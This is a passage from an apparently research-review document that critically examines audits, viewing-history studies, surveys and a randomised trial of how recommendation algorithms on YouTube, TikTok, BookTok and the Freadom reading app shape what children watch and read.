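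In April, more than 200 organisations and experts signed an open letter, organised by the advocacy group Fairplay, asking YouTube to ban AI-generated videos from the Kids app and stop recommending them to anyone under 18 (Gioino, 2026). YouTube replied that it already limits such content in the app to a small set of high-quality channels, that it is developing AI labels for the app, and that the 15 channels named in the *Times* article are not on YouTube Kids. Fairplay's Rachel Franz objected that YouTube deals with the channels journalists find but not with the wider problem. Gioino's headline, *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids*, goes further than the *Times* evidence, which came mainly from Shorts and included only three examples from the Kids app that were sent to YouTube.

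The review shows that YouTube's recommender suggests AI-made videos to an account with a toddler's viewing habits, but not that it favours them. If such clips now make up a large share of new Shorts for toddlers, a random selection would also contain many. The developmental psychologists the reporters interviewed worry that the clips overload small children or blur their sense of what is real. One creator, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan, answered that children's television has relied on visual effects for years. The review cannot settle this disagreement because no children took part.

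### TikTok's mode for under-13s

Americans who give TikTok a birth date that makes them under 13 get a kids' mode with no search, comments or messages. Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2025), in *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids*, audited it with 19 test accounts whose stated ages were 3, 7 or 11. One account collected more than 500 videos, and the others collected about 50 each. Many were repeats, which left 485 different videos.

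Two researchers labelled each video using criteria from American children's privacy law. A video counted as child-directed if it had at least one of the following: characters, celebrities or toys that appeal to children; activities such as simple songs or games; young children on screen; or advertising aimed at children. Of the videos, 83% had none of these. The most common category was nature, with 201 videos.

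Only nine videos were inappropriate, mostly because of sexual or profane lyrics in the background music, but 7 of the 18 smaller accounts received one within roughly their first 50 videos. A mode for small children should do better, although the risk is much lower than the one critics allege in TikTok's main feed.

The 83% is not a measure of harm, because a video that is not child-directed, such as a film of a waterfall, can be harmless to a six-year-old. Figueira and colleagues are more concerned about boredom. About a quarter of the main account's videos appeared at least twice, and once the same 17 videos repeated in the same order. They argue that bored children will lie about their age to get the regular app, where videos of their favourite characters are plentiful. This is plausible, but the audit did not test it.

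The accounts for ages 3 and 11 received much the same videos, and so did the accounts with boys' and girls' names. Samples of 50 are too small to rule out modest differences. The researchers did not test whether the feed adapts to what a child watches, so the results are better evidence of which videos TikTok offers children than of how it ranks them.

### Does YouTube steer children away from Kyrgyz?

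Many parents in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, believe that YouTube is teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. During earlier fieldwork with 15 families, researchers saw children watch 74 videos, 70 of them in Russian, but the children could have chosen Russian themselves. To find out what YouTube offers, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026), in *Empire Amplifier*, used automated browsers in Kyrgyzstan and had Kyrgyz students label the language of 10,741 videos.

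For new users in Bishkek, YouTube's homepage recommended Russian and Kyrgyz videos about equally often. The mix was almost the same in Kochkor, a village where hardly anyone speaks Russian at home, so the recommendations did not follow the local language.

Search results favoured Russian more clearly. Escher and colleagues translated popular search terms so that each topic appeared in both Kyrgyz and Russian. For topics that interest children, the odds of a Kyrgyz result were about an eighth of those for adult topics. Words that look the same in both languages, such as "Minecraft", brought up mostly Russian videos.

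The third experiment tested recommendations directly. Each simulated viewer built a watch history by playing ten videos for about five minutes each, then browsed at random for eight steps while the software recorded the top six recommendations at each step. The ten videos were for either children or adults and in either Kyrgyz or Russian, and the researchers ran each of the four combinations more than 40 times. YouTube kept recommending mostly Russian videos after Russian children's videos, and mostly Kyrgyz videos after Kyrgyz videos for adults. After Kyrgyz children's videos, it at first recommended more Kyrgyz videos than any other kind, but by the eighth step English videos and videos without words had both overtaken them.

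This is stronger evidence about the recommender than most audits provide because it includes an adult viewer for comparison. YouTube can evidently keep a feed in Kyrgyz, but it didn't do so for a child. The child's feed drifted towards English and wordless cartoons, however, so the search results support the parents' specific fear about Russian better than the recommendations do.

Escher and colleagues rule out a simple shortage of Kyrgyz children's programmes, since two channels alone hold more than 1,300 hours of them. They leave open whether popularity explains the drift. A recommender that learns from which videos the same people watch would follow a Kyrgyz cartoon with whatever its other viewers watched next, which in Kyrgyzstan may often be foreign. It would then be repeating an existing viewing habit, and probably strengthening it.

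On a shared device, where the simulated child took over a browser that an adult had used to watch Kyrgyz videos, the recommendations stayed mostly Kyrgyz for all eight steps. Even when the child watched Russian cartoons, it got more Kyrgyz recommendations than on a separate device. The mixed history gave the parents the result they wanted in this case, but many of the extra recommendations were feature films, which a small child might well ignore.

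Escher and colleagues base their claim that YouTube shapes children's identities on their fieldwork, in which children quoted Russian videos and sang songs from them. The audit did not measure the language any child speaks.

### Accounts that pose as teenagers

Audits of teenage feeds usually use test accounts that simulate a teenager with a particular worry. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened TikTok accounts for supposed 13-year-olds in four countries and paused briefly on videos about body image and mental health. Yu (2022) reports in *TikTok pushes harmful content to teens every 39 seconds, new report claims* that there were eight accounts. The group defined harmful content as videos about topics such as eating disorders, weight-shaming, self-harm and sexual assault. Taken literally, this definition would include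 a teenager describing her recovery from anorexia as well as a video promoting starvation.

In December 2026 the group, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, published *The Looks Trap*, a new audit about "looksmaxxing", a trend in which boys and young men try to improve their appearance by any means, from exercise to severe diets, unregulated drugs and injections. Faisal (2026) reports in *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos...* that researchers ran six accounts as 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland. They paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building, scrolled for two hours, and analysed 6,781 recommended posts.

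The Center for Countering Digital Harm summarises its findings on a campaign page, *Eight Minutes. That's All It Took*. One TikTok test account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes, and another received suicide or self-harm content within five. By the second hour, a quarter of recommended posts broke TikTok's rules. After the researchers simulated worsening anxiety about the body, the accounts received 19 times as many suicide and self-harm recommendations.

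Measuring posts against TikTok's published rules is a clear improvement on the 2022 definition, although the campaigners still decide which posts break them. The figure of a quarter also applies only to the later part of the test, but Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026) applies it to recommended videos in general. The article says that TikTok continues to insist it protects minors, and that its rules prohibit this material.

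If each of the six accounts scrolled for two hours, 6,781 posts works out to about one every six seconds, so a first exposure at eight minutes came after about 75 posts. The reported times to first exposure are presumably from the fastest of the six accounts, and the slowest or average time would be just as informative. The 19-fold rise is reported without counts. An increase from 2 posts to 38 and one from 20 to 380 are both 19-fold, but they would mean very different things for a boy using the app.

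Revealing Reality's *Exploring what children can see on social media in Mexico* (2026), published by the children's rights charity 5Rights, did more to imitate real children. The researchers interviewed 12 children, collected recordings of their feeds and copied part of the lists of accounts they followed. All 12 children used profiles registered as adults. The team then ran ten avatars on TikTok, Instagram and X, two for each of five themes: depression, sexual content, violence, eating disorders, and the glamour of being a drug trafficker's wife. One avatar in each pair had the adult age the child had entered, and the other had the child's real age.

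The adult-aged avatars ran for 12 days, with about an hour of use in total. Researchers did nothing but scroll for the first four days, liked and followed relevant accounts for the next four, and searched for the theme for the last four. On day eight, after less than 40 minutes of use, the depression avatar on TikTok received its first video that explicitly mentioned suicide. By day 10, almost everything in its feed was about sadness, anxiety or hopelessness. Ten of 30 videos shown to the sexual-content avatar on day eight came from profiles that advertised pages on paid adult sites, although TikTok's guidelines bar sexualised material from its main feed.

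X showed the violence avatar the uncensored corpse of a murdered singer on day three, before the researchers had liked anything. But the avatar already followed accounts chosen by a boy who had described seeing a lot of blood and dead bodies, so its feed did not start out neutral. X allows violent posts if they are labelled and not too gory. For the eating-disorder avatar, material on that topic appeared only after direct searches, not through recommendations.

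The avatars with children's real ages met some extra barriers, such as a blocked search for "chicas sexys". But the violence avatar with a child's age saw violent posts at almost the same intensity as the one with an adult's age. The accounts with children's ages ran for only two days, and the researchers escalated their behaviour much faster, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of age. Revealing Reality says its avatars "illustrate what can be shown – not what will be shown", and the report does not estimate how often children see such content.

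### Lingering and the comparison feed

A test account that lingers on every video about muscles and skips the rest behaves much more consistently than most boys do. A real 13-year-old also stops for football, a joke or somebody's dog, and each of those changes what his feed recommends. On the other hand, a boy who is preoccupied with his looks may scroll for hours every day for months, so a two-hour test could understate what he sees. Researchers can make a test account's behaviour more realistic by asking boys about their own. Kids and Youth describes a looksmaxxing study by the Centre for Young Lives, a British research organisation, which combined accounts posing as a 14-year-old boy with group discussions among 33 boys and young men.

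Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, show how much the simulated behaviour matters. They built software that learns which actions push TikTok's feed towards a chosen topic. It scores each video from 0 to 1 for how closely it fits the topic and from 0 to 1 for how negative it is, and calculates a reward:

reward = 1 − distance from the target / √2

Each video is scored first for negativity and then for how well it fits the topic. If the target is (1, 1), a cheerful cat video at (0, 0) is as far away as possible and gets a reward of 0. A very sad video that only half fits the topic, at (1, 0.5), is 0.5 away and gets 0.65. The software tries likes, skips and longer viewing, and learns which actions bring the highest rewards. It got TikTok to serve twice as much negative mental-health content as in a control run. These were not children's accounts, and the software was built to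 find such content, so its feed doesn't represent an average one. But the control run does provide a baseline for measuring the difference.

The other audits vary a good deal in what they compare their feeds with.

| Audit | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Radesky and colleagues | Earlier screens in the same random walk |
| *New York Times* review, in The Star | None reported |
| Figueira and colleagues | Accounts with other ages and names |
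| Escher and colleagues | Adult and Russian-language viewers; shared devices |
| Center for Countering Digital Harm | The same accounts before the simulated anxiety worsened |
| Revealing Reality | The same avatars on earlier days |

Comparing an account with its own past shows that the feed responds to behaviour, but not that TikTok treats self-harm differently from cookery. To test that, an auditor would also need accounts registered to 13-year-old boys that linger just as long on something harmless, and others that scroll without lingering. If lingering on cooking videos filled a feed with recipes as quickly as lingering on videos about body image filled one with extreme diets, the fault would lie in applying an ordinary mechanism to dangerous material and in leaving that material on the platform. If the extreme diets arrived faster, the ranking itself would seem more at fault.

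These audits show that a platform can serve particular material to an account of a given age that behaves in a given way. That is enough to establish that a safeguard has failed, because a company that bans self-harm videos for 13-year-olds should not recommend them to any 13-year-old. The audits cannot show how many children see the videos, which requires children's own viewing histories, or how the videos affect children who watch them.

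### Repeating an audit

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier audits, mainly those of Boeker and Urman and of Vombatkere and colleagues. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, and the link Vombatkere and colleagues gave did not work, so Mosnar and colleagues rebuilt most of the method themselves. In early 2025 they ran pairs of bots through 250 videos a session, for up to four sessions. One bot in each pair had a simulated interest and the other served as a control.

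They first ran two bots that behaved identically, and found that their feeds had little in common. The team measured the similarity of two videos by dividing the number of hashtags the videos shared by the number of distinct hashtags across both. The average across the two feeds was about 10%, whereas Boeker and Urman had reported an average similarity of 35% some years earlier. With so much random variation, one account's feed is weak evidence of what another account will see, and an audit with six accounts can easily include one extreme case.

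The strongest influence on the feed had also changed, from following a creator in the earlier audits to watching a video for longer in 2025. It therefore makes sense to simulate longer viewing, and a teenager can shift a feed without pressing anything. When bots liked videos on their chosen topics, the share of such videos in their feeds fell at first and rose above the share for bots that watched for longer only after about 1,000 videos. A shorter test would have suggested that likes have no effect or that they reduce the share of such videos.

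Even that result is uncertain. Mosnar and colleagues used European data-protection law to request TikTok's records of their bots. The watch histories matched almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes made in the phone app appeared as expected. TikTok may therefore receive no signal when a researcher likes videos in a browser.

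TikTok also banned five of the bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it finished. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the team had to give up. Conclusions about which bots had received a personalised feed also depended on whether the team measured a drop in the popularity of recommended videos or a change in the videos' hashtags.

The bots had adult interests such as pets, food and films, so these results do not contradict any particular finding about self-harm or looksmaxxing. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their tests within a short period, the results did not differ significantly, which suggests that a careful audit can be reliable for the weeks in which it runs. Comparisons over years are much weaker. The 2022 and 2026 audits by the Center for Countering Digital Harm used different countries, simulated interests and definitions of harm, and TikTok changed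 in between, so they cannot show whether it has become safer for a 13-year-old. Mosnar and colleagues have released their code and data so that others can rerun the audit as TikTok changes.

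## Records of what children watch and read

Researchers need children's viewing histories to learn what they watch, rather than what a platform could show them. Woods, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers*, collected some from families in a midwestern American state. Of the 361 children in the study, all about two years old, 258 (71.5%) watched YouTube or YouTube Kids at least occasionally. Nearly half of the sample regularly watched only the main site, while 5.5% regularly watched only YouTube Kids. Many parents did not know that the Kids app existed.

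### The last ten videos

The researchers helped the parents of regular viewers copy links to the last ten videos the child had watched. If parent and child shared an account, they left out the parent's own viewing. Between 2022 and 2024 they collected 1,032 different videos from the histories of 158 children. Nine trained coders scored the videos in six categories.

| Category | Examples | Share of videos |
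|---|---|---|
| "Bedazzling" (effects that grab attention) | Flashing graphics, giggles that have nothing to do with the content | 39.1% |
| Vicarious pleasure | Other people eating sweets, playing with toys or having a birthday party; slime; diggers at work | 48.6% |
| Branded content | Brand-name toys or food; a visit to a named zoo | 15.9% |
| Educational content | Low: reciting colours. High: teaching one idea in several ways, with pauses for the viewer to answer | 33.0% low, 16.7% high |
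| Positive role modelling | Low: Bluey puts on her seatbelt. High: characters share and discuss fairness | 36.9% low, 15.4% high |
| Negative role modelling | Low: vanity, a brief unsafe act. High: violence, constant teasing | 16.2% low, 5.7% high |

Woods and colleagues judge the quality of the videos to be rather low. Half had no educational content, and only one in six taught something in a way that suits a two-year-old. But serious bad behaviour was rare, and 227 of the videos were programmes made for television or another platform, such as *Sesame Street*, which a toddler could have watched without YouTube.

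The researchers also gave each video a total score by adding its points for education and positive role modelling and subtracting its points for the other four categories. Scores could range from −5 to 4, and the average was 0.03. A plain film of diggers on a building site scores −1 because it counts as vicarious pleasure, and the same film with somebody counting the diggers scores 0. Many parents would see no fault in either. Vicarious pleasure also includes showing off luxury goods, which is closer to what critics of YouTube object to, so the 48.6% includes both harmless videos and more doubtful ones.

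Newer videos tended to have more attention-grabbing effects, branding and vicarious pleasure, which Woods and colleagues take as a sign that creators are competing for views. But newer videos also had more educational content and positive role modelling. They were also longer, and longer videos have more room for all of these features.

*Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem* (Wei, Yang and Chen, 2026) provides better evidence that such competition is rewarded with views. Wei, Yang and Chen used AI models and keyword rules to classify 4,208 videos from 56 YouTube channels built around real children. Within the same channel, videos with "emotional bait", such as exaggerated fear or distress in the title or thumbnail, had about 66% more views than videos without it. Videos with product placement had no such advantage. Creators who see this difference have a reason to put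 a crying child on the thumbnail. However, view counts do not show whether the viewers were children, or whether YouTube recommended these videos more often or people clicked on them more.

### Self-control, income and childcare

Woods and colleagues expected toddlers with weaker executive function to watch more of the flashy, branded and pleasurable videos, partly because such children might find a recommended video harder to resist. They measured executive function with three tasks. In the first, the child had to leave a sweet snack under a clear cup for up to 20 seconds until a bell rang. In the second, the child had to point to a small fruit drawn inside a picture of a larger, different one. In the third, the child had to sort objects by size on a tablet, then sort them the opposite way.

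None of the three scores was significantly associated with the content the children watched. Children who watched YouTube also did not differ significantly on the tasks from children who never watched it.

This null result is weaker than it looks, partly because the tasks did not separate the children well. Half scored at least 3.5 out of 4 on the snack task, and half scored no more than 0.33 out of 2 on the fruit task. Ten videos are also only a rough guide to what a child usually watches. A sample of 158 will detect a correlation of 0.22 about four times in five but will usually miss one of 0.1. Parents of two-year-olds do much of the choosing, so a child's own preferences may barely affect the viewing history. Toddlers who could not complete a single trial of the snack task were more likely to watch YouTube (89%, against 70% of the others), but this finding came from an unplanned analysis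 and needs a fresh test.

Two family characteristics did predict the quality of what a child watched. Quality scores averaged 0.64 points higher, about half a standard deviation, for children who did not attend childcare, and they also rose with household income. Both differences became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, such as the parent's age and ethnicity, so the evidence for them is weaker. Parents at home may look for educational videos to make up for the lack of childcare, and richer parents may have more time to check what their children are watching.

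Woods and colleagues also suggest that YouTube may have chosen videos based partly on what it knew about the parent, since most of the children watched on a parent's account. If so, some of the apparent effect of income would work through the recommendations, but this study cannot separate that part from the rest.

The sample was also well off, with more than half of the parents educated beyond a four-year degree. YouTube viewing was more common among children with a single parent, a parent without a job or a parent from an ethnic minority. Woods and colleagues therefore suspect that in the wider population a larger share of toddlers watch YouTube, and that the videos they watch are of lower quality.

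### Older children and earlier samples

Bonus, Dore and colleagues (2024), in *You Do You[Tube]!*, asked 358 American parents to submit videos that their children, aged eight or under, had recently watched. Coders found that in-depth lessons were rare among the 973 videos and that physical aggression was common. Woods and colleagues report that about a third of these videos had any educational content, and that three-quarters of the children had watched at least one video with problematic content. Since the average family submitted fewer than three videos, many of the videos must have had problematic content, perhaps 40% if it was spread evenly.

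These results are worse than those from the toddlers' histories, where 22% of videos showed any bad behaviour. Age probably explains some of the difference, since the older children in the Bonus sample watched fewer educational videos than the younger ones. The two teams also used different definitions.

Bonus and colleagues also asked parents about benefits, which most content analyses leave out. Parents said the videos often made their children happy, helped them bond with other people and let them explore niche interests. Older children watched more often with friends, and their parents thought this strengthened the friendships. Parents can see whether siblings enjoy a video together, which a coder scoring the video for its lessons cannot, but parents are not neutral judges of what they allow.

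In 2020, Common Sense Media published an earlier analysis of more than 1,600 videos watched by young children. Michigan Medicine's *Young Kids’ YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads* reports that only about 4% had high educational value, and that some of the most popular showed little more than hands unpacking toys. Common Sense Media's *As Online Videos Dominate Young Kids' Screen Time* reports that 95% of the videos for the youngest children contained advertising. The 4% cannot be compared directly with the later figure of 16.7%, because the 2020 sample included children up to eight and Woods and colleagues rewrote the coding scheme to suit toddlers.

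Another recent estimate is close to theirs. Researchers at SRI Education, an American research organisation, built a machine-learning model to detect educational content and estimated that 16% of the videos preschoolers watch include mathematics or literacy, according to the programme for SRCD's *All Joy, No Learning?*, a conference session on child development. The two estimates are less comparable than they appear, because the model detects two school subjects at any depth, while the human coders looked for good teaching of any kind.

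### How a child reached a video

The links in the toddlers' viewing histories identified each video but not how the child came to it. YouTube may have recommended the video or started it through autoplay, or a parent may have searched for "Wheels on the Bus". The links also did not show whether a child watched to the end or skipped after ten seconds. The histories therefore describe what the toddlers watched, but not how much of it came from the recommender.

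They also leave out families who used only YouTube Kids, because that app did not offer a viewing history with links until February 2025, after the researchers had finished collecting data. Children in those families could be watching quite different videos. Enders Analysis' *YouTube and kids* (2025) found that about a third of the YouTube Kids videos it sampled for ages 5 to 8 were educational, but the sample was not drawn from children's viewing.

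One way to fill the gap is to ask children. For Ofcom's *Life on the small screen*, an older British study, researchers first recorded what children watched on every platform and then discussed particular examples with them, including how they had found each one. This is a better way to learn how children find videos than collecting a list of links, but it still depends on a child remembering whether she searched for a video or just tapped on it.

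Without such data, writers on children and YouTube often cite a figure for all users, that recommendations drive 70% of viewing. Woods and colleagues cite it as a share of views, but Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, was speaking about watch time when he gave the figure on a panel at the CES trade show on 10 January 2018. CNET's *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch* (2018) first gave the share as more than 75%, then corrected it that afternoon to more than 70%. CBS News's copy of the story still has the uncorrected number.

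The figure is nearly nine years old, covers viewers of every age, and predates Shorts, where the feed picks nearly every video. Mohan contrasted recommendations with search. The news reports do not explain how YouTube counted autoplayed videos or videos from channels the viewer already subscribed to.

Viewers described their habits differently that year. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2018), 81% of YouTube users said they watched recommended videos at least occasionally, but only 15% said they did so regularly. Both accounts could be right, because heavy users account for a large part of total watch time, and people may not think of the videos on their home screen as recommendations.

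The 70% figure suggests that recommendations have long mattered more than search on YouTube as a whole, but it is weak evidence about children today. The share could be higher for a nine-year-old scrolling through Shorts and much lower for a toddler whose father plays the same three songs every evening. The figure also doesn't measure how much viewing the recommender causes. If YouTube had stopped recommending videos in 2018, people would have searched for some of them, and total viewing would have fallen by less than 70%.

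### BookTok and other routes to a book

Usage records for children's reading are much scarcer. Freadom's logs, which supplied the data for a randomised trial, are an exception. Most of the other evidence comes from surveys of teenagers about how they find books, and much recent interest is in BookTok, the loose community of TikTok users who post videos about books. TikTok's recommender determines which of these videos users see, but not which books the people in them choose to discuss.

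*Discovering a Good Read* (Rutherford, Singleton and colleagues, 2024) reports the best survey, which covered 13,217 secondary-school students aged 11 to 18 in four Australian states between March 2022 and June 2023. The 71% who read books in their free time were asked how they found them and could choose any number of answers.

| Way of finding books | Share of teenage readers |
|---|---|
| Other books by an author they like | 61% |
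| Friends | 57% |
| The book of a film, TV show or game | 55% |
| Visiting a bookshop | 48% |
| Family | 47% |
| Library resources | 33% |
| Browsing BookTok, Bookstagram (Instagram) or BookTube (YouTube) | 28% |
| Influencers on social media | 27% |

The 28% covers three platforms, so the share for BookTok alone can be no higher. It is a share of the students who read for pleasure, and equals about a fifth of all students surveyed. The habit was more common at 16 to 18 than at 11 to 13, and among girls and gender-diverse students than among boys. One student told the researchers that "the TikTok algorithm really like knows what to recommend to me", while another found her taste too niche for BookTok.

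British figures are similar, though they mix teenagers with adults. The Bookseller's *YouTube narrowly beats TikTok for young adults discovering books online* reports a Nielsen survey of people aged 14 to 25, about a third of them under 18. In the survey, 41% found books through friends, 34% through YouTube and 32% through TikTok. The friends may have heard of a book on TikTok first, which this kind of survey cannot trace.

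Romance is the top genre among books that buyers of all ages find through video apps, according to NielsenIQ's *The age of social reading*. Australian teenagers who read fiction, however, gave romance 2.87 stars out of 5, behind fantasy (3.57), mystery and crime, dystopian fiction and humour. When Rutherford and colleagues asked students which book they had most enjoyed in the past year, *Harry Potter* came first, but *It Ends With Us*, Colleen Hoover's adult novel about a violent marriage, came fourth. BookTok did much to make Hoover's novel famous.

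Its popularity among 11- to 18-year-olds lends some support to the worry that BookTok leads children to books written for adults. However, the survey did not cover how the students found it, and reading it is less worrying at 17 than at 12. Kaiser (2026), in *Gen Alpha teens read the swoon without the spice*, reports that BookTok also fuels teenagers' demand for love stories without adult content. The article is a newspaper feature, and neither it nor the survey measures how many younger teenagers read explicit novels because of a video.

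The strongest claims for BookTok are about motivation. The Bookseller's *More than half of young readers credit BookTok with sparking passion* reports a Publishers Association poll of 2,001 people aged 16 to 25, in which 59% gave BookTok or book influencers some of the credit for their love of reading. In the same poll, 68% said BookTok had inspired them to read a book they would never otherwise have considered, which is more telling because it at least involves a comparison with what they would have read without BookTok. But the answers are self-reported, mostly by adults, and the poll was run by a trade body whose members sell books.

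In Australia, the students who read no books for pleasure were also the heaviest users of social media. Some 44% of these non-readers said that it was hard to find anything good to read, so their hours on feeds had evidently not solved that problem. In Britain, the share of children who enjoy reading fell to a 20-year low in 2025, after BookTok had been popular for several years. It has since risen to 36.1% of those aged 8 to 18, according to the National Literacy Trust's *Our latest research shows modest rise in children's reading engagement* (2026). Enjoyment might have fallen further without BookTok, but any enthusiasm it created was too weak, or reached too few children, to prevent the decline.

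## A randomised trial of recommendations in a reading app

In July 2021, Agrawal and colleagues randomly assigned children using Freadom, the English reading app for Indian children, to stories chosen either by editors or by a recommender, and recorded what they read over the next two weeks. This design allows an estimate of what children would have read without the recommender, which a survey of BookTok's teenage readers cannot provide. The researchers knew of no earlier large study of an educational app that had changed only the recommendations. An earlier test of a recommender in Smile and Learn, another children's app, had also added a new panel to the screen, so children may have used the panel because it made the app easier to navigate.

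### The editors' list and the personal list

Stones2Milestones, which makes Freadom, had about 7,500 users a day in 2021. Some children joined through their schools, and others through parents who downloaded the app. The company's education specialists choose stories to suit each school grade, and the app displays them in rows called trays, with names such as "Trending Now" and "New Releases". A story usually ends with a short quiz.

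The trial changed one tray, "Recommended Story". Before the trial, the app filled this tray with a random selection from a list that editors drew up each week, so its contents were not personalised. The control group kept this arrangement.

In the treatment group, each child's tray held the 15 stories that the matrix factorisation model ranked highest for that child, with the weekly updates described earlier. The logs left out any session in which a child clicked on nothing, so the researchers often could not tell which stories a child had seen and passed over. The rule that removed the top three stories after a child had ignored them on two days was a workaround for this gap. If a child stayed away from the tray, the order did not change.

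The recommender ranked stories by predicted engagement score, and the researchers used the same score to judge the result. A finished story counts as 1, a started one as 0.5 and an opened description as 0.3, so a child who finishes two stories, gives up on a third and looks at the descriptions of two more scores 3.1. The researchers agreed the weights with the company to reflect its aims, but the weights can give odd results, such as a score of 1.2 for opening four descriptions without starting any of the stories, which is more than the score for finishing one. Agrawal and colleagues also counted finished stories and estimated reading time, neither of which depends on the weights.

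### Why most children did not qualify

Before the trial, the researchers tested their model on stored records, measuring error as the average squared gap between predicted and actual scores. A model that always predicted the same score had an error of 0.131. The error fell to 0.102 when the model accounted for how keen each child was and how popular each story was. Adding personal taste reduced it to 0.096, a further drop of only about 6%. A modest gain in accuracy can matter when a tray shows just the top 15 stories, but researchers cannot tell from stored records how many extra stories a child would open if the list were better. Agrawal and colleagues give this as a main reason for running a trial.

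Only users with at least 60 recorded interactions, about 15% of the total, could take part, so the trial covers the app's most active users. Stories had to meet the same threshold, and 92% did. The researchers' figures suggest that a lower threshold for children might have produced recommendations almost as good. Raising the minimum from 20 interactions per child to 100 reduced the error by less than 1%, whereas raising the minimum per story from 20 to 60 reduced it by nearly 4%.

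### Two weeks in 2021

The researchers randomised 7,750 eligible children in a trial that ran from 22 July to 4 August. Nearly half of the children whose results they analysed were in grades 2 and 3. The tray being tested looked the same in both groups, the other trays did not change, and nobody told the children about the new system. Only 3,023 of the randomised children opened the app during the two weeks, since users of such apps often drop out, and only 525 viewed a story in the tested tray.

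Agrawal and colleagues compared all the children who opened the app, whether or not they used the tray. Comparing only the 525 who used it would have been a mistake, because a better list may attract children who would otherwise have ignored the tray. Those children may be less keen readers than its regular users, which would make the two groups different. Leaving out children who never opened the app does not create this problem, because a child had to open it before seeing either list.

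The researchers also dropped 40 children who had apparently finished more than ten stories in one session, which they attributed to errors in the logs. When they instead dropped the 5% of children with the highest daily counts, the results barely changed.

### What the percentages amount to

Engagement rose by 60% in the personalised tray, with a standard error of 17 percentage points, and by 14% across the whole app, with a standard error of 7. The true effect usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so the effect in the tray is clearly above zero, but the effect on the whole app could be anywhere from about zero to 28%.

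| Average per child over two weeks | Editors' list | Personal list |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised tray: engagement score | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Personalised tray: stories finished | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Personalised tray: minutes of reading | 1.04 | 1.94 |
| Whole app: engagement score | 3.79 | 4.32 |
| Whole app: stories finished | 1.89 | 2.25 |
| Whole app: minutes of reading | 12.65 | 15.15 |

The gain across the app was two and a half minutes in a fortnight, or about 11 seconds a day. At that rate a child would finish one extra story every five or six weeks. The researchers estimated the minutes by adding up the midpoints of the company's time ranges, such as two to four minutes, for the stories each child finished.

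Most children did nothing in the personalised tray. Its average rose because a minority used it more, with the child at the 95th percentile finishing two stories there instead of one. Once the software exists, a change like this costs a company very little, so it may be well worth making. But 11 seconds a day seems very unlikely to change how well the average child reads.

Only 0.9 of the 2.5 extra minutes in the table came from the personalised tray. The other 1.6 came from trays that were identical in both groups. Perhaps children who found a good story stayed and looked around. Chance could also explain the extra time on those trays, because none of the other popular trays showed a significant difference by itself. The treatment group had also finished slightly more stories before the trial, with an average of 57 per child against 53 in the control group. That difference was not significant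 either, and when Agrawal and colleagues adjusted for past use, the effect on the whole app hardly changed.

The increase across the app suggests that children did not simply shift their reading from other trays to one. The researchers infer that children preferred the app to whatever else they would have done, which is reasonable, but the trial did not record what those alternatives were. The extra minutes could have replaced YouTube, homework or a book read with a grandparent, and the effect on a child's English would be very different in each case.

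### Heavy readers and unusual tastes

Agrawal and colleagues expected the recommender to be most helpful to heavy users, because the model had more data about them, and to children with niche tastes, because editors choose stories for a typical child. They counted a story as popular if it was in the top quarter by past completions, and a child's tastes as niche if more than half of the stories the child had finished were not popular.

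| Group | Gain in engagement score in the tray | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Niche tastes | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Popular tastes | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Heavy users | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Light users | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Heavy users with niche tastes | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Heavy users with popular tastes | −0.02 | 0.12 |

Children with popular tastes did about as well with an editor's list as with the algorithm. The trial detected no gain from the algorithm for these children, even among those who used the app heavily.

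The "niche" label is broader than it sounds, because three-quarters of all stories fall outside the popular quarter. A child who picked stories at random would easily qualify, and 839 of the 1,412 heavy users were classed as niche. Some of them may have specialised interests, but others may have already read the popular stories and moved on. The researchers reply that many heavy users still had popular tastes, so heavy reading alone does not make a child niche. However, heavy reading could still explain the label for some children.

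It is also uncertain whether heavy users gained more because the model had more data on them. Its predictions were only slightly more accurate for frequent users than for infrequent ones. A simpler possibility is that heavy users open the app more often, so the same improvement in a list redirects more of their reading and produces a larger change in the total.

The new list also drew in children who had not been using the tray. Among those who had not opened a story there in the two weeks before the trial, the average number of stories finished in the tray rose by 0.10, more than double the control group's figure. Among recent users, it rose by 0.50, or 56%.

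### Personal taste, popularity and variety

The trial's personal list and editors' list differed in more than personalisation. The recommender had learned from past behaviour which stories children in general tended to finish, while the old tray chose at random from the editors' selection. A plain popularity chart might therefore have produced part of the 60% gain. Some evidence supports this, because the stories the recommender showed most often earned significantly higher engagement per showing than the stories shown most often in the control group. Agrawal and colleagues take this to mean that their model had picked out stories many children liked.

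Two results suggest that personal matching accounted for a good part of the gain. Children with popular tastes did not gain, though they should have if popularity were the whole explanation, and the least-shown stories did better in the treatment group. With a third group given a popularity chart, the researchers could have measured how much of the gain came from matching.

When the recommender chose, children with niche tastes saw less popular stories than other children did, but when the editors' system chose, both groups saw stories of about the same popularity. The recommender therefore made children's lists differ more from one another, at least in popularity. It may still have reduced variety across the group as a whole. The average ranks and percentiles in the paper suggest that the treatment group saw about 620 different stories in total, compared with about 830 in the control group.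 Random selection spreads children across a list, whereas a ranking repeatedly selects the stories with the best predictions. None of these measures shows how varied each child's reading became, which is what a parent worried about narrowing tastes would want to know.

### Five months on either side of a threshold

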